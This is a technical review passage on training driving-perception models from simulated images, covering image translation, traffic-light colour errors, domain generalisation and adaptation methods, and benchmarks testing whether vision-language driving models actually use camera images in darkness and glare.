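No photographs exist of simulated streets, so a network that translates rendered images into realistic ones has to learn from rendered and real images that don't match in pairs. The usual training rewards the network for making its output indistinguishable from the real images. If the real streets are lined with trees and the game's are not, the network can earn that reward by adding trees. *REGEN* (2025), which describes a translation method for games, notes that earlier methods painted trees in the sky for this reason.

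Even imperfect translation can help. Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues at Ford trained a lane detector on one real dataset, CULane, and tested it on another, TuSimple (*Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*). They replaced part of the real training set with rendered images, or with translated versions of them, and kept the total size constant.

| Share of training images replaced | Rendered (F-measure) | Translated (F-measure) |
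|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| 30% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| 60% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| All | 4.0% | 6.7% |

Translated images gave better results than untranslated ones at every share, and the detector could be trained on twice as many of them before its F1 score (also called the F-measure) fell. With no real images left, the score collapsed for both versions. Part of the gain at 30 per cent may have come from the images' content, because the rendered images showed highways, as do all the images in TuSimple, while CULane also includes city streets.

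Newer methods keep the network's output close to the original scene by using G-buffers, the intermediate maps that a renderer makes before its final image. *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses five of these maps, which give depth (the distance to each pixel), the direction each surface faces, and the material's base colour, metallicity and roughness. The maps are fed to a video diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video appears. A text prompt sets the weather and the time of day.

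Lu, Liao and colleagues train the system on both rendered and real videos, in two stages. Rendered videos have exact maps but look artificial, while real videos look right but have maps estimated by another network, which makes mistakes. The system first learns from 1,795 rendered clips how the maps relate to a picture. The researchers then freeze everything it has learned and train only a small set of additional weights on 5,819 real clips, so that the system learns real light and textures without forgetting how to follow the maps.

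Two networks, a YOLOv8 detector and SegFormer, were trained on translated CARLA videos to test the translation. The detector was then tested on real driving photographs from nuImages, and SegFormer on images from Cityscapes. Neither network trained on images from its test dataset.

| Training images | Detection (AP50) | Pixel labelling (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA images | 35.1% | 32.4% |
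| Translated, guided by edges only | 37.4% | 35.2% |
| Translated, guided by depth only | 30.9% | 37.4% |
| Translated, guided by base colour only | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Translated, guided by all five maps | 40.6% | 40.8% |

Base colour alone produced more than half of each gain. Depth alone improved pixel labelling but made detection worse than no translation. Lu, Liao and colleagues point out that a depth map cannot easily represent both near and distant parts of an outdoor scene. If translation removes a distant car, its box stays in the label file, and the detector learns to report a car on empty road. That would hurt detection much more than pixel labelling, where distant cars cover few pixels, though the study does not check this.

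They also tested the two-stage training, judging the videos rather than detectors trained on them. When they mixed rendered and real clips in a single stage, the system sometimes drew a car's front where its rear should be, or distorted the road markings. When they kept two stages but did not freeze the part that processes the maps, the videos were further from real ones than with a single stage, and light and shadow became less realistic.

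An improvement of 8.4 points is large for a change that leaves the scenes and labels untouched, but translation closed only about a fifth of the gap to the 76.4 per cent that SegFormer reached with real Cityscapes images. Training on the translated CARLA images also gave a lower score than the 45.1 per cent that Jadon and colleagues got from untranslated GTA5 images. The training settings may differ between these studies, and if the CARLA labels lacked some classes, as SHIFT's do, translation could not make up for it.

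### When the lamp changes colour and the label does not

When a model translates a simulated street into realistic video, each traffic light keeps the simulator's label even if its colour changes. *Zero-shot Synthetic Video Realism Enhancement via Structure-aware Denoising* (2025) shows examples from two video models. VACE turned a red light greenish, and in other cases washed out the colour or blurred the lamp. Cosmos-Transfer1 preserved the shape of the scene but often failed to show the light's correct state. The paper's own method kept the red light red from frame to frame.

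This error is easy to make because a lamp a few pixels wide hardly affects how realistic a whole frame looks, so training a network for realism does little to correct it. NeuralSRender's guidance maps may also not show which lamp is on. None of the five records emitted light, and base colour describes what a surface reflects, so the maps show the lit lamp only if the simulator happens to write it into the base-colour map.

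Vehicle lights pose the same problem. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) tested programs that edit images on request by having them turn the brake lights of rendered vehicles on or off. Every program was worse at turning lights off than on, and the general-purpose ones also repainted 4 to 88 per cent of the vehicle's body. If images are labelled "off" on the basis of such edits, some will still show lit lamps.

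A small error rate in translating a common class can make a network misclassify a rare one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a translated dataset has 10,000 red lights and 300 yellow ones, and translation turns 5 per cent of the red lights yellow. The dataset then has 500 yellow-looking lamps labelled "red" and 300 labelled "yellow". If the two groups look alike, a network trained on them makes the fewest training errors by calling every yellow lamp red.

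The usual scores ignore the state of a traffic light, so the gains from NeuralSRender do not show that its lamps have the right colour. When Jang and colleagues replaced half of the photographs with untranslated CARLA images, detection of traffic lights improved but recognition of their colours got worse.

Developers could check the lamps automatically, because the simulator records which pixels each one covers. They could paste the original lamp back into the translated frame, or discard frames in which its hue no longer fits the label. Checking the glow around the lamp is safer, because a strict check of the lamp's hue would also discard realistic images of clipped red lamps, which look yellow but are correctly labelled "red". These images are the most important examples for training a network to drive at night.

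## Which training methods make models less sensitive to lighting?

Developers who can't get better images can still change how a network learns from the ones they have. Researchers usually test such methods by training models on the same GTA5 images and scoring them on real streets. Domain generalisation methods use only these source images and aim to produce a model that works on streets it has never seen. Domain adaptation methods also use images from the target streets, usually without labels.

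### Changing colour and style during training

Colour augmentation randomly alters each training image, typically by changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, while keeping the labels the same. A network that relies on the exact grey of GTA5's roads then makes more training errors than one that relies on their shape and position.

Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, measured the effect on two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which analyses a scene by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. DeiT-S is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. The scores are averages over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, which is a large and varied collection of street photographs.

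| Change to the GTA5 images | ResNet-50 (mIoU) | DeiT-S (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Random colour changes | 37.9% | 36.5% |
| Painting styles and colour changes | 40.7% | 40.0% |

Colour augmentation added 6.4 points for ResNet-50 but only 1.3 for the transformer, whose scores on BDD100K and Mapillary fell by almost a point each. Eisenhardt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers depend less on texture, so colour augmentation would have less to correct.

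The last row uses style randomisation, which repaints each training image in the style of another picture. A pretrained network first converts both pictures into features, the numbers it computes for each part of an image, arranged in channels. In each channel, the program then gives the street image the mean and spread of the painting:

new value = painting's spread × (old value − street's mean) / street's spread + painting's mean

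Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1 in the street image, and a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.3 in the painting. A value of 0.3 in the street image is one spread above the mean, so it becomes 0.9, which is one spread above the painting's mean. A second network turns the altered features back into an image, which has the street's layout and the painting's colours and textures.

Earlier studies used as few as 8 or 15 styles. Eisenhardt and colleagues drew on 10,000 paintings, which raised the average score of a smaller network, ResNet-18, from 23.1 to 32.5 per cent. The complexity of the paintings' textures made no difference. Paintings worked better than styles taken from the target photographs, even though those photographs show real street lighting. The benefit therefore seems to come from variety, which makes appearance an unreliable clue, rather than from resemblance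 to the target.

A network can also reduce the effect of lighting internally. Instance normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over the image and divides by its spread. If a whole scene receives half as much light and nothing clips, the first layer's outputs all shrink by about the same factor, and the division cancels it. It cannot fully cancel the change from day to night, because the light also comes from different places. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, a survey of more than 40 methods, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) report that normalisation helps in a network's early layers but does harm in the deeper ones, where it also removes information about the objects. RobustNet is more selective. It compares the features of an image with those of a colour-altered copy and suppresses only the relations between channels that differ between the two images.

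Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LASA* that random styles can make different classes look alike, and that normalisation discards details that distinguish them. Their method instead takes its changes from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. For each labelled pixel, it looks up CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a car in rain" and translates that into image features. It then assigns the new values within each channel by rank, so that the pixel with the lowest original value gets the lowest new one, and so on. This changes the distribution of values but keeps their spatial order. Training uses two versions of each image's features and penalises the network if its predictions for the second differ from those for the first.

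On ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, the complete method raised the average mIoU from 29.6 to 42.1 per cent. The night score rose from 14.1 to 23.7 per cent, but the model still mislabelled most of each scene.

In *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Jeon, Hong and Byun (2025) also try to use lighting information instead of discarding it. A small network summarises the conditions in each image, and the system adds that summary to its text description of every class, roughly as if "a car" became "a car at night". Training also penalises the model for labelling an image differently from a copy with altered colours, blur and noise, which encourages it to give the same labels even when the class descriptions change with the lighting.

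### Small additions to a frozen foundation model

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for other tasks. Examples include CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images. To label street pixels with such a model, a developer attaches an output network, called a head, and trains it on GTA5. Training the foundation model as well can overwrite what it learned from real photographs. Freezing it and training only the head preserves what it learned, but its features are then not adapted to labelling streets.

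Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, add a small trainable part between the frozen layers. Each layer outputs a feature vector for every patch of the image. Their module, Rein-G, compares each vector with 100 learned vectors, called tokens, and converts the similarities into weights:

weights = softmax(*f* · *T*ᵀ / √*c*)

Here *f* holds the patch vectors, *T* holds the tokens, and *c* is the length of each vector. The softmax gives each patch positive weights that sum to 1. A small network turns the weighted mixture of tokens into a correction, which the module adds to the patch's features before the next layer. One token contributes nothing to the mixture, so a patch whose features are already suitable can match that token. All layers share the small network, which helps keep the module to about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 304 million parameters in the large version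 of DINOv2.

Wei and colleagues trained several foundation models on GTA5 in three ways. The table gives average mIoU over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary.

| Foundation model | Everything trained | Frozen, head only | Frozen, with Rein-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.0% | 52.9% | 59.2% |
| EVA02 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| DINOv2 | 61.7% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| Radio | 66.4% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Rein-G did best with every model. Full training fitted the GTA5 images most closely but generalised worse, the usual sign of overfitting. Rein-G's advantage depends on the source data, though. When Wei and colleagues trained on real Cityscapes images instead and tested on other real datasets, full training scored higher than Rein-G with EVA02 (69.0 against 67.5 per cent).

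Augmentation helps much less when the foundation model is frozen. AdvStyle, which searches for image styles on which the network performs poorly, raised the average for DINOv2 by 1.1 points with full training and by 0.6 with the model frozen. PASTA, which randomly alters an image's coarse and fine patterns, raised it by 1.5 points with full training and by 0.1 with the model frozen. A frozen model cannot overfit its features to GTA5's colours, so augmentation has less overfitting to prevent.

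A model that tolerates changes in brightness may still fail on noise. Wei and colleagues trained Rein-G on Cityscapes and tested it on Cityscapes images artificially damaged at the highest strength. It scored 81.5 per cent with altered brightness but 13.1 per cent with the shot noise typical of dim images. HGFormer, an older and smaller model, scored 32.9 per cent with the same noise. On ACDC's real night images, Rein-G did better than HGFormer, scoring 70.6 per cent against 52.7. The artificial noise was evidently unlike what the ACDC camera recorded at night, but Rein-G could still perform poorly in cars whose cameras pass more noise on to the model.

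### When aligning features can fail

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled images, which are easier to obtain than labelled ones. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* that labelling one Cityscapes image by hand takes about 1.5 hours, and labelling an image taken in bad weather takes 3.3 hours.

Many adaptation methods try to make features from the two domains indistinguishable. In the adversarial version, one network, the discriminator, learns to tell source features from target features, while the main network learns to produce features that defeat it. Wei and colleagues trace this approach to a theory by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, set out in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a problem with two classes, the theory bounds the error of a model *h* on the target:

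target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½ *d* + λ

The divergence *d* measures how differently models can behave in the two domains. Any two models of the kind being trained disagree with each other on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and ½ *d* is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model can achieve. If the source error is 5 per cent, ½ *d* is 30 per cent and λ is 4 per cent, the target error is at most 39 per cent and may be far lower.

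Developers can measure the source error with their labels and estimate *d* from unlabelled images, but they cannot measure λ without target labels, and alignment can increase it. For example, a third of the traffic lights in the drawn images described earlier are yellow, compared with perhaps 3 per cent on a real road. Suppose that training matches the two sets of features perfectly and that the model classifies every drawn light correctly. Because the features now have the same distribution in both domains, the model must also classify a third of the real lights as yellow, so at least 30 per cent of its classifications are wrong. The source error and the divergence are both zero, so λ accounts for all of this error.

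Clipping causes a similar failure even if the proportions match, because a clipped red lamp can have the same pixel values as a correctly exposed yellow one. If the crop shows nothing else, no model can label both correctly, and aligning their features does not help.

The general reason, according to Fan, Ma and colleagues, is that matching the overall distributions does not keep the classes separate. Their method computes an average feature vector, or prototype, for each class. It then trains the model to place the features of pixels from both domains close to the prototype of their own class and far from the others. Target pixels have no labels, so the method uses the model's predictions as labels and filters out the uncertain ones.

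### Self-training on unlabelled images

In self-training, a model learns from its own guesses. *CoPT* (Mata, Ranasinghe and Ryoo, 2025) describes it as the dominant approach to adapting pixel-labelling networks. It uses two copies of a network. The teacher copy labels the target images, and the student copy trains on those "pseudo-labels" and on the correctly labelled source images. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, for example by a thousandth of the difference. This averaging makes the teacher steadier than the student.

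The student gets a harder version of the task than the teacher, because neither would improve if the student simply copied the teacher. Rein-A, the adaptation half of Rein++, uses two such versions. In one, it pastes objects from GTA5 into a real target image and combines their true labels with the teacher's labels. In the other, it hides random parts of a target image from the student, which must still reproduce the labels the teacher gave after seeing the whole image. SAM2, a separate model that outlines objects without naming them, helps to sharpen the boundaries. Training updates only the Rein-G additions and the head.

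Training the Radio model on unlabelled Cityscapes images raised its score on separate Cityscapes images from 71.9 to 78.2 per cent. The much smaller SegFormer reached 76.4 per cent when trained with real labels. But Radio's gain applies to a known target with a known camera, and a developer would have to repeat the procedure for another target.

Adding unlabelled images from the target conditions helps less when training starts from real daytime images. Rein-G, trained on Cityscapes alone, scored 77.6 per cent on ACDC's test images. The best version of Rein-A, which also used unlabelled ACDC images, scored 78.4. On Dark Zurich, a set of night-time street images, Rein-A scored 71.5 per cent, compared with 60.2 for MIC, a leading earlier method, but part of that lead comes from Rein-A's stronger pretrained model.

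The main danger is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes. Mata and colleagues note that small and rare classes suffer most. For example, when Wei and colleagues adapted all of DINOv2's weights instead of only the Rein-G additions, the model scored 45.9 per cent instead of 71.0 on traffic lights and 0.3 per cent instead of 65.7 on bicycles. The average over all 19 classes was only 5.4 points lower.

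Discarding uncertain pseudo-labels may not stop the student from learning the teacher's mistakes at night, when networks trained on daytime images become badly overconfident, as they did on the SHIFT dataset. If the teacher confidently labels clipped red lamps as yellow, those labels would pass the filter and train the student to make the same mistake.

### How the methods compare on real streets

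The table shows models trained on GTA5 without any images from the target datasets. "None" means ordinary training with no special method.

| Method | Pretrained network | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | ACDC, all | ACDC, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.8% | 30.5% | 35.0% | – | – |
| Painting styles and colour changes | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.1% | 38.2% | 42.8% | – | – |
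| RobustNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 36.6% | 35.2% | 40.3% | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| CSDS | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 48.5% | 46.1% | 49.4% | – | – |
| None | ResNet-50, CLIP (frozen) | 46.0% | 41.9% | 46.0% | 29.6% | 14.1% |
| LASA | ResNet-50, CLIP (frozen) | 55.9% | 50.2% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 23.7% |
| DIDEX | MiT-B5, ImageNet | 62.0% | 54.3% | 63.0% | – | – |
| None | DINOv2 (frozen) | 68.1% | 60.0% | 68.9% | – | – |
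| SoRA | DINOv2 | 71.8% | 61.3% | 71.7% | – | – |
| Rein-G | Radio (frozen) | 71.9% | 62.9% | 71.7% | – | – |
| SIFR | CLIP and DINOv2 (frozen) | 71.3% | 62.5% | 72.0% | – | – |

The scores for CSDS, DIDEX and SoRA come from Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey, and those for RobustNet and both rows with a CLIP ResNet-50 come from Zhu and colleagues. CSDS borrows styles from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. DIDEX first uses a diffusion model to turn GTA5 images into realistic ones. SoRA trains only the components of the foundation model's weights that matter least to its general knowledge.

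*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) presents SIFR, a method that combines features from CLIP and DINOv2. It normalises them by the mean and spread of their smooth, large-scale variation, where changes in illumination and contrast mostly appear. In a test with models trained on Cityscapes, this normalisation scored only half a point higher than ordinary instance normalisation.

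The pretrained network matters more than the training method. DINOv2 with no special method beats the best ImageNet-trained ResNet by 14 to 20 points on each dataset, while the special methods add only a few points to a frozen DINOv2. Schwonberg and Gottschalk found that the current leader among ResNet-101 methods scores just 0.9 points higher than the best of early 2023. The rows also differ in their output networks and training length, so small differences mean little. The top three methods are within 1.6 points of each other on BDD100K, but changing one Rein-G setting, the number of independent directions its tokens can use, moved its score on that dataset by 3 points.

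There is little evidence on how well GTA5-trained models perform at night. The best score in the table is 23.7 per cent, and none of the three leading methods has a comparable figure, because their published ACDC results come from models trained on real Cityscapes images. Bai and colleagues report 57.9 per cent at night for such a model, compared with 74 to 84 per cent in snow, fog and rain. Wei and colleagues' 70.6 per cent is not directly comparable, because Bai and colleagues list an earlier version of Rein at 55.9 per cent, which suggests that the two papers tested differently. In both papers, night is the hardest of the four conditions.

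### Have foundation models already seen these streets?

Foundation models learn from enormous collections of real photographs before they are trained on video-game images, so results such as Rein-G's 71.9 per cent on Cityscapes do not measure only transfer from a game to real roads. Li, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Set Pivot Learning* that these collections may include the target streets themselves, and that nobody can rule this out when the pretraining data are so large and partly private. They conclude that the usual definition of domain generalisation, which requires an unseen target, no longer fits such models.

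Foundation models can label streets to some extent without training on labelled street images. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) includes three such systems, which match image features to the names of the classes. They averaged 27 to 36 per cent over ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary. The best scored 38.2 per cent on BDD100K, the same as a ResNet-50 trained with paintings and above the 30.5 per cent of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on GTA5.

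Training on GTA5 still helps a great deal. A frozen DINOv2 with a head trained on GTA5 scores 60.0 per cent on BDD100K, about 22 points more than that best system, although the two use different foundation models. The model seems to learn from the game's labels where one class ends and the next begins, in features that already represent real streets. The choice of features matters as much as this training. When Wei and colleagues trained only the head on the same GTA5 images, DINOv2 averaged almost 13 points more than CLIP.

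The older results also relied partly on real images. Nearly all the ResNet models started from ImageNet, and several methods also took styles from it during training. Schwonberg and Gottschalk criticise that practice because it brings real images into a test of whether models can learn without them. The older results differ from the newer ones in degree, since ImageNet is far smaller and was not collected for driving.

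If a model works, the source of its knowledge matters to a car maker only for predicting how well it will work elsewhere. A model trained on many photographs of German streets may do worse in a city that few people photograph. It may also do worse in the dark, which Wei and colleagues list among the conditions that pretraining data underrepresent. Testing on street images recorded after the foundation model was finished would ensure that the test images were not in its training data, though similar ones might be.

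### Does ignoring colour harm traffic-light reading?

The scores in this section also count all traffic lights as one class, so a method could remove all information about lamp colour without lowering its score. RobustNet could do this because it suppresses information that changes when a program alters an image's colours, such as the difference between a red lamp and a green one.

Hue changes can also make the training labels wrong. The red lamp in the earlier example has a hue of 10°. Rotating that hue by 50° makes the lamp yellow, and rotating it by 110° makes it almost pure green, but the label is still red. A consistency penalty makes this worse because it trains the network to give the same output for the original and altered lamps. Cameras shift hue much less than this unless the lamp clips. Random rotations of about 10° would cover the gamma and white-balance shifts calculated earlier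 for this lamp.

No published test appears to measure how these training methods affect a model's ability to tell red, yellow and green traffic lights apart. The closest evidence is about finding the lights. With ResNet-50, Eisenhardt and colleagues' painting styles and colour changes raised the average score over all classes by 13.4 points but the traffic-light score by only 3.4, and on Mapillary the traffic-light score fell by 1.3. Traffic signs, which are also small and colourful, gained 11.3 points. With the larger ResNet-101, traffic lights gained 7.6 points, compared with an average gain of 10.9.

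Lost colour could explain this, since a lit lamp's colour helps to distinguish it from its surroundings. A simpler explanation is that repainting an image can blur small objects, as Eisenhardt and colleagues note. However, Rein-G, which involves no repainting, also left DINOv2's traffic-light score on Cityscapes almost unchanged, at 67.3 per cent compared with 67.2 for full training, while the average rose by about 6 points. Traffic-light scores may be hard to improve at this image size.

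A developer can avoid most of the risk by using separate models to find signals and to classify their state, as Bosch's system does. The detector can be trained with strong colour changes because it has to find signals whatever their colour. The classifier should be trained only on changes that a camera could produce, such as different exposures with realistic clipping, or on recoloured lamps whose labels are changed to match. To check whether this precaution is necessary, a developer could train the classifier with and without large hue changes and count how often each version confuses red with yellow on real night images.

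## Do vision-language driving models use what the camera shows?

A vision-language model answers questions about a street in words instead of labelling pixels. An image encoder, often a foundation model such as CLIP, turns each camera image into feature vectors. A small network converts these vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question as one sequence and builds its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text.

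Some vision-language models also drive the car. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes these systems as having two parts. A vision-language model takes inputs that include images from perhaps six to eight cameras, instructions and the car's own state. An "action head" then turns the model's output into a driving action.

This design allows the model to answer without using the images. The language model has learned from text which answers usually follow which questions, and "slow down and watch for pedestrians" is sensible advice at almost any junction. If the right answer can be predicted from the question alone, training rewards a guess as much as an answer based on the camera images.

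### DriveBench and the test without images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built the DriveBench benchmark to test how much the models' answers depend on the images. They started from DriveLM, a collection of questions about real street scenes. In its questions on the car's own next move, about 78.6 per cent of the answers were "going straight", so a model could score well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues chose 200 scenes with a more even mix of answers and dropped questions that could not be answered from images of a single moment.

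The resulting 1,261 questions cover what an object is doing (perception), what it will do next (prediction), what the car should do (planning), and how the car will steer and at what speed (behaviour). The team put the questions to 12 models: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models, and two models trained for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins.

Each model answered questions using clean images, images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, and completely black images. Five kinds of damage imitate weather and light (brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain), and two imitate water or an obstacle on the lens. Three imitate sensor faults (a dead camera, lost frames and wrong colour saturation), two add blur, and three imitate transmission errors.

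GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the answers out of 100. Each cell in the table gives the mark with clean images, the average over the 15 kinds of damage, and the mark with black images.

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 / 35 / 36 | 51 / 50 / 49 | 76 / 75 / 73 | 45 / 44 / 50 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30 / 27 / 18 | 49 / 43 / 6 | 61 / 63 / 53 | 51 / 50 / 39 |
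| InternVL2 8B | 32 / 33 / 34 | 46 / 38 / 49 | 53 / 55 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 20 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 17 / 16 / 9 | 44 / 40 / 5 | 69 / 68 / 65 | 43 / 40 / 28 |
| Dolphins | 10 / 11 / 11 | 33 / 30 / 40 | 53 / 54 / 61 | 9 / 8 / 12 |

GPT-4o's scores hardly changed when the images were blacked out. Some of this may reflect lenient marking, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which marked the answers, also gives credit for a fluent explanation. In one example, it scored the same answer 86 when given only the marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when also given the question, and 60 when given a description of the scene as well.

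Multiple-choice accuracy avoids that problem. Perception questions have three options and behaviour questions have four, so random guessing would score about 33 and 25 per cent respectively.

| | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
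| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

With 200 questions per column, differences of a few points mean little. But four of the seven models did about as well on perception without images as with them, and far better than random guessing. The questions contain clues because they name the camera and give the object's position in its image. For example, a car near the right edge of a rear camera's view is more likely to be doing some things than others.

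Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B fell well below the guessing level on perception. A model that guessed would score higher than 17.5 per cent, so these two may have declined to answer many of the questions. Declining would be the right response to a black image, though it lowers the score.

### Why an unchanged score in the dark can be bad news

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with daytime images, and 60 again after a program darkens them. If it still answers 58 correctly with black images, it was barely using the camera, so darkening the images could hardly lower its score. If it answers only 30 correctly with black images, it was using the camera and was robust to the darkening. Only the test with black images distinguishes these cases, because the first two scores are the same in both.

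A score at the guessing level also has little room to fall. On DriveBench's behaviour questions, GPT-4o chose the right option just 25.5 per cent of the time with clean images, which is no better than guessing. The 15 kinds of image damage lowered its average mark only from 45.4 to 44.3, while people's fell from 69.5 to 54.1. The human marks are less precise than the models', because people answered only a sample of the questions.

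Some of the models' resilience to darkness comes from using the image. In one darkened scene, GPT-4o recognised the low light and picked out a bus and a pedestrian. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports DriveBench results for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In the dark, its accuracy fell from 42.8 to 36.2 per cent on perception questions and from 46.2 to 40.4 per cent on planning questions, so it was evidently using the images to answer them. On behaviour questions, it scored 60.5 per cent in both conditions.

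Averages can also hide answers that change in opposite directions. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, therefore counted how often six small open models changed their answers when a program added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene. The proportion of answers that changed ranged from 13.4 per cent for Moondream 2B to 39.3 per cent for PaliGemma 3B. A low proportion may indicate a fault but does not prove one, because some questions have the same right answer in fog.

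All six models scored higher on real night scenes than on clear daytime ones. LLaVA-OneVision scored 93.1 per cent at night and 78.7 by day. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the answer to many of the questions, such as whether to turn on the headlights, is "yes" at night, which favours models inclined to say yes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because SmolVLM leaned heavily towards "no" and still gained 10 points at night. The models may just be recognising that a scene is dark, which requires using the image but not locating particular objects in it.

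### Driving plans in the dark

Another shortcut for a model that plans a path is to rely on the car's recent motion, which is a good guide to its next few seconds. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) warns that simulated tests reward progress and penalise collisions, so a controller that gives nearly the same command all the time can look competent. One of its checks is to mirror the camera image. If the steering does not change to match, the controller is not using the image to steer.

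*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested planned paths on 5,689 moments from real drives, with artificial damage to the sensor data. It measured the average distance over three seconds between the planned path and the path the car actually drove, and how often the planned path would have hit something. The table gives the results for darkness. UniAD has no language model, and the other systems all use the same one.

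| System | Path error, clean | Path error, dark | Collisions, clean | Collisions, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.85 m | 0.29% | 0.50% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.65 m | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 m | 0.57 m | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| The same, with adaptation | 0.39 m | 0.50 m | 0.14% | 0.19% |

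Darkness raised the path error of every system, so all of them used the cameras to some extent. OpenEMMA's path error rose least in relative terms, and its collision rate fell slightly. It also receives five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, which may be enough to produce a mediocre plan without the camera.

Lidar and radar reduced the harm only slightly in this test. The path error rose by 0.18 metres with them and 0.22 metres without, even though Liao and colleagues had left the lidar data undamaged because lidar works in the dark. When they made the images too bright instead, the error rose by 0.02 metres with lidar and radar and 0.13 metres without, although that test also damaged the lidar data. They do not explain the difference between the two tests.

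The adaptation in the last row uses the model's own probabilities. For each of 32 samples before the test, the system drafts one path from the cameras, one from lidar and one from all the sensors, then trains on the draft to which the model assigns the highest probability. The method assumes that more probable drafts are more reliable, although Liao and colleagues note that language models tend to be highly confident whatever they produce.

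### Does confidence fall when the image is poor?

A model's confidence is useful in a car only if it drops when the model is likely to be wrong. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in five models with at most 10 billion parameters, small enough to consider for use in a car. They added glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstructions to images from four sets of driving questions.

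Their glare is a bright spot placed at random in the image. The method comes from the *Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB)*, in which Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on six camera views at a time, with 20 kinds of image damage, including changes in lighting.

The table shows how glare affects models' performance on questions that involve counting, locating and comparing objects in street scenes. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Mammen and colleagues do not report average confidence, so the last column gives its upper limit, which is the sum of the accuracy and the calibration error. The average confidence equals this limit if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

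| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | Calibration error, clean → glare | Implied confidence, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 49.5 → 63.4 points | 92% → 93% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 54.7 → 63.3 points | 93% → 93% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 29.5 → 40.4 points | 74% → 78% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 19.1 → 21.9 points | 69% → 67% |
| DriveFusionQA 4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 23.8 → 22.0 points | 59% → 58% |

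The models' confidence appears to have barely changed, even though four of the five lost 5 to 13 points of accuracy. In glare, Qwen3.5 was probably about 93 per cent confident but right less than a third of the time.

Mammen and colleagues also tested whether a separate uncertainty score, which takes account of the image, could pick out the wrong answers. In this test, 50 per cent is no better than chance. Glare lowered the result from 64.7 to 52.1 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.0 to 60.0 per cent for Qwen3.5, so the uncertainty score became less useful in conditions where a warning was more necessary.

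The same glare changed no model's accuracy by more than a point on questions from French driving-theory tests. Models may be able to rule out some of the answer options using general driving knowledge, so without a black-image test it is unclear how much of that stability comes from coping with glare.

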